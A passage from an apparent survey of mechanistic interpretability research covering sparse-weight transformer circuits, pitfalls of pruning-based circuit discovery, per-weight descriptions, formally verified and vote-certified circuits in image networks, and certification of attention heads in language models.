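Gao and colleagues report that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. Studying only the sparse model would therefore have revealed a real weakness in the dense ones, which is useful in practice. The shared errors are weaker evidence that the dense models compute the same average, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

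In larger chat models, a shared error can misleadingly suggest a shared mechanism. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many items a bracketed list contained, which is a different task from judging its depth. Llama tended to count too few, while Qwen and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma often turned an odd count into a nearby even one. More similar failures would be expected if diluted attention were the only cause. Qwen and Gemma also differed internally, since rescaling the output of a late feed-forward layer helped Qwen modestly and did almost nothing for Gemma.

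Gao and colleagues have more direct evidence for the quotation marks. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, for whether a line should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. The dense model therefore contains something that works like the sparse model's representation of quote type. However, training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of model would develop the same circuit if trained separately.

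Comparing circuits directly is also difficult, because the result can depend on the method of comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the ten top-scoring attention heads in each. The lists overlapped a great deal when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far less when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

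### What the seven-node diagram leaves out

Gao and colleagues got the bracket circuit down to 7 nodes partly by simplifying it by hand. They left out 11 numbers inside attention heads in the next layer and 48 neurons in a later layer, which together have 1,217 connections. They reasoned that these parts mostly repeat or amplify signals already in the circuit.

They tested this on the attention layer that strengthens the average. Setting its contribution to zero raised the model's loss over the training data by 0.004. Replacing it with a simple linear function of the earlier head's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. On this data, the layer therefore mostly amplifies the earlier signal, and the diagram makes up for it by scaling that signal up. Gao and colleagues warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

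The bracket circuit uses 4 edges, but its remaining components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. For the quotation-mark circuit, the figures are 9 and 41. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the quotation-mark circuit just by following its connections, without using a task to locate it, but they think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

They also tried reducing every node in their circuits to two values, as in a logic gate. This often worked, but the results were noisy. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful levels, which mark positions outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. This node isn't a logic gate, but it is easy to understand, like the neuron in the XOR network that counts its inputs.

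### Circuits that pruning created

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on short English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to solve a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and to decide whether a sentence should end in a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, though on the question-mark task only two of them did, and the circuits looked understandable.

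The replication then tested whether the pruned circuits were part of the original models. One test used a nonsense task that no sensible model of English would perform, in which the word after a phrase such as "when Leo ran," should be "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but not much harder.

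For example, suppose one node adds 2 to the score of "is" after a male name, and another subtracts 2. In the full model they cancel out, so the name has no effect on "is". If pruning deletes the second node, the name has a strong effect. Pruning a large model involves a huge number of such choices, and the search keeps whichever ones lower the loss.

Pruning also changed how components worked. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and still worked because the few nodes left in it responded only to names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit, so a label based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

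The clearest failure came from the indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged". The next word should be "her", for Mia. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules fitted equally well:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
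| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. The 100 pruning runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples, and 77 of them reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender. The simplified copies of bracket-matching networks failed in much the same way.

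Normalisation may cause part of the problem. Deleting nodes makes the activations smaller, and the last rescaling step then enlarges what remains, so a few nodes can have far more influence than they had in the full model. Holding the rescaling at its original values led to much larger circuits. It also improved the results on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened them in the smaller one.

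The replication set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Its author chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. Because the methods differ, the results don't show how often the original method produces circuits that misrepresent the model's computation. The author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

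Replacing nodes with their averages is not a complete safeguard either. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on real text, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. The bracket circuit has better support than the circuits in the replication because its predicted failure on long lists also appeared in the full model, which would have been unlikely if the circuit existed only after pruning. But this result supports the account of averaging and thresholding more than it supports each of the four edges.

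### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, and the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead and tried to describe when each one matters across the kind of text the model was trained on. They automated the work:

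1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to pick them out. One function might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where the function is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore the weight only where the function is false, and measure again.

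If a description is good, step 3 repairs nearly all of the damage and step 4 repairs almost none. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, which repairs 90% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, which repairs 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so here it is 0.9. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for no more than half of all tokens.

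The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, a weight's average score on ten new samples of text had to pass reliably:

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
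| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the first column, the dense models look at least a third as interpretable as the sparse Python model, but nearly all of that apparent interpretability disappears on new text. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. Changing which of four language models wrote the functions did not change the ranking of the four models, but it changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, so the percentages are less certain.

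Most nonzero weights still failed, even in the best model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zero weights, which make up about 99% of the Python model and need no explanation.

The method can also refine a neuron's label. One neuron in the Python model could reasonably be called a "number detector", and its nine nonzero input weights have separate roles, with different weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

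The result depends on which tokens the functions can use as input. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same mark can open a string or close it. When they could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score was 0.83. They would probably still fail to describe a weight whose role depends on something further back, such as a bracket at the start of a long list.

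A description can pass the test by predicting when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight computes. For example, we can't tell from the "import or from" function whether the weight makes the next word more or less likely. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the first, so nobody knows yet whether the descriptions would hold for unfamiliar code.

In dense models, reading weights directly is much less reliable. Research published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, found that this method can miss important circuits and highlight connections that never matter on real text. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections studied raised the model's loss by only 0.01.

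### How far sparse training can scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of comparable ability. Much of the difference arises because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a large matrix don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way, and suggest aiming for an interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

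Researchers could keep circuits interpretable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described going beyond that as a challenge. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Starting from an existing dense model would take less compute, but just deleting its smaller weights doesn't seem to make its circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on an image model and found that the weights became more modular, but the circuits grew larger on average.

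Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, keep the dense model's behaviour but rewrite its weights. They replace a weight matrix W with a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each number computed between A and B reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs, so researchers can treat it as a node in a circuit. Fitting A and B took less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to match the original model equally well, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, with some further training to correct accumulated errors, and one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

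Some of the doubts about the pruned circuits also apply to these. Yan and colleagues rank nodes by how strongly each pushes the model towards the right answer, keep the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. This method can leave out nodes that push against the right answer, so the kept nodes can do better on the task than they do inside the full model.

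## Image-classifier circuits checked over whole regions of input

Researchers tested nearly all the circuits described so far on a sample of inputs. Such tests can miss failures between the sampled inputs, such as the sudden jumps in the activations of InceptionV1's curve neurons. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in small image networks that provably match the full network on every input within a small distance of given images.

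### What the verifier has to prove

The guarantee depends on a distance ε and a tolerance δ. For an image x, a circuit passes if

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. N(z) is the full network's score for the correct class, and C(z) is the score after setting everything outside the circuit to zero.

Suppose a network with one input z computes ReLU(z) + 10 ReLU(z − 1), and a circuit keeps only the first neuron. At z = 0.9 both return 0.9, so testing that input alone reveals no difference. If ε is 0.2, the region around 0.9 extends to 1.1, where the network returns 2.1 and the circuit returns 1.1, so the circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the circuit passes because the second neuron outputs zero throughout the region.

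Existing programs, called verifiers, can prove statements about the output of a single network. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and the circuit into one:

```
             +--> full network -------------> score --+
input z  ----+                                        +--> within δ?
             +--> copy, other parts at zero -> score --+
```

A verifier can start by computing the range of values each neuron can take. Simple ranges are often too wide. For example, if z is between 0.7 and 1.1, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges separately gives −0.4 to 0.4. Better verifiers track how neurons depend on the same inputs, and split the region into cases where a given neuron is on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, a ReLU network is a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But each neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, so Hadad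 and colleagues limited this splitting to 45 seconds per question.

The search for a circuit is simple:

1. Start with the full network.
2. Take one component, beginning with the last layer.
3. Remove it if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go on to the next component until all have had a turn.

### How often sampled circuits fail

For comparison, the team ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on the example images, three per circuit. It then used the verifier to check whether these "sampled" circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. The networks classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet).

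| Dataset | Components in the network | ε | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits faithful throughout | Verified circuit: size | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

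(The paper gives the MNIST network 31 neurons in some places, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

The sampled circuits took less than a second each. All the verified circuits were faithful throughout the region, as the search guarantees, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On MNIST, the sampled circuits usually failed somewhere in the region, and the verified circuits needed about three more neurons to avoid this.

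The comparison somewhat understates how well sampling can work, because those circuits only had to match the network on three unaltered images. Testing them on altered copies too would probably have caught many of the failures, but could not have proved that none remained.

The regions are also very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ordinary digital image stores it in steps of about 0.004, so the GTSRB region contains no other ordinary image. When Hadad and colleagues widened the MNIST region to 0.05, no sampled circuit passed, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 brought the verified circuits to an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little, though some of these components may have stayed only because the verifier ran out of time.

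The choice of output matters too. In the classifiers, the main test covers only the correct class's score. Suppose the network scores a picture 6 for "bird" and 4 for "plane", while the circuit scores it 5 and 7. With a tolerance of 2 the circuit passes, although it would answer "plane". The team tried two other tests on MNIST:

| What has to hold throughout the region | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that pass | Verified circuit: size |
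|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digit's score stays within 2 of the network's | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| The correct digit keeps at least half its lead over the runner-up | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| All ten scores stay within 4 of the network's | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

Part of the increase in the last row comes from the other nine output neurons, which can be left out of the main test. Even so, the small circuits are faithful to one score rather than to everything the network computes.

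### Varying the values of removed components

Zero can be an unusual value for a removed component, so Hadad and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the image fixed and varies the values of the removed components. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every set of values those components take when the full network processes a slightly altered image.

The team found circuits in the usual way, replacing removed components with zeros or averages, and then applied this test. The verified circuits again passed every time:

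| Dataset | Found with zeros: pass | Found with averages: pass | Size with zeros | Size with averages | Verified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 90% of the network because the tolerance was 0.1, compared with 2 in the main test.

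This test is less strict than it sounds, because the removed components take their values from a nearly identical image and so still carry information about the original. If the region contained only the original image, they would keep their normal values and even an empty circuit would match the network. This probably explains why the verified MNIST circuits are smaller than those found by setting removed components to zero. Using values from a different image, as in an interchange intervention, would make the test stricter.

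### Why removing parts one at a time can get stuck

A search that removes one component at a time can miss a much smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It joins the outputs of six parts with XOR:

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | a XOR b |
| 6 | b XOR b, which is always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, and so do parts 4 and 5. The network therefore outputs b, which part 1 could do alone.

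The search can remove part 6, but after that, removing any single part breaks the circuit. Without part 2, for example, nothing cancels part 3, and the output becomes a XOR b. The search therefore stops at five parts, although part 1 alone is enough. To reach part 1 alone, it would have to remove parts 2 and 3 together, and parts 4 and 5 together. The same thing can happen in a ReLU network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

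"Minimal" can therefore mean several things:

| Name | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

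The circuit made up of parts 1 to 5 is locally minimal, because removing any one of them breaks it, but the paper gives it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

Even subset-minimal circuits are not unique. Part 1 alone is one, and pairing part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5 gives four more. Méloux and colleagues found the same on a larger scale in trained XOR networks, which had many valid circuits.

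Removing parts one at a time does reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it. In the toy network, part 1 alone is faithful, but adding part 2 breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit if the test varies both the image and the removed components' values, the region supplying those values is at least as large as the image's, and any mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs on some single input. Real networks can easily violate the last condition. With A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(x + y − 1), some inputs give A = 0 and others give B = 1, but no input gives both.

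When the property holds, there is also a way to find the smallest circuit. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. For example, if the groups are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the smallest set that includes a member of every group is {A, C}. On the MNIST network, the team listed groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier runs per image. This gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched it.

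### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A researcher who starts from different photographs of crocodiles may find a different crocodile circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem with repeated searches and a vote:

1. Take 50 images of one class and make 1,000 random subsets, leaving out each image with a probability of 60%.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on every subset.
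3. Keep a component if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. Reject it if it is missing from more than 95%. Abstain on the rest, which also stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee comes from the subsets that leave out a changed image. If someone replaces one of the 50 images, 60% of the subsets don't include it, and the search gives the same result on those as before. The change can therefore affect at most 40% of the votes, so a component with 95% support keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. Two changes could affect 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the votes, so with these settings the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced image. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the 1,000 subsets only estimate the true shares.

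Anani and colleagues state that the circuit "provably remains unchanged", but they prove only that the majority decision stays the same. If a component's support fell from 95% to 55%, it would still have a majority, but a new run of the method would abstain on it and leave it out.

The main experiments used the image classifier ResNet-101, with circuits for 100 classes. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the searches took place, and on three kinds of unfamiliar image:

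| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

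These accuracy gains are large, but they don't measure how closely the circuits match the full network. On ImageNet-A the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of the images. The test runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so false alarms don't lower its score, and a "crocodile circuit" that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Each figure is also for the circuit size that did best on that set of images.

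For the class "digital watch", the components kept by the vote respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those it abstained on respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard these hand and wrist components as spurious. A circuit without them may be a better watch detector, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful description has to include them. The one-position copies of the bracket-matching networks were similarly more accurate than the originals on deep strings.

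The method works better with more examples. With 1,000 images per class, the guarantee could cover 59 changes, and the circuits still beat the ordinary ones. But in a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by only about two percentage points.

### Language models and readable descriptions

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. In language models, researchers have so far mostly verified single parts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether attention heads in GPT-2 small keep attending most to the same token when the numbers representing the tokens change slightly. Wang and colleagues had labelled two of these heads as duplicate-token heads. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one on all 60 prompts and the other on only one prompt.

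A missing certificate doesn't prove that a head's attention changes, because the bounds may be too loose. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so any rewording of the sentence falls outside the certified region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, using sparse autoencoders and similar stand-in networks. On a scale where 1 means the same 20 features, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the stand-in.

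Verifying a circuit can show that 16 neurons are enough to classify a handwritten 7, but not what those neurons compute. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, instead proved that a circuit matches a readable program for closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuit has three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. Somani had to remove the model's normalisation and replace an attention head with a program, so the proof doesn't show that the original model works this way. Before the head was replaced, a circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit got all 512 right only when it included all 144 attention heads.

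A description can also be tested by how much it helps in proving facts about a model's behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested descriptions of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. Better understanding made the proofs shorter, and descriptions that matched the model more closely gave a minimum nearer its real accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small errors with no recognisable pattern, because a worst-case proof must assume they all add up.
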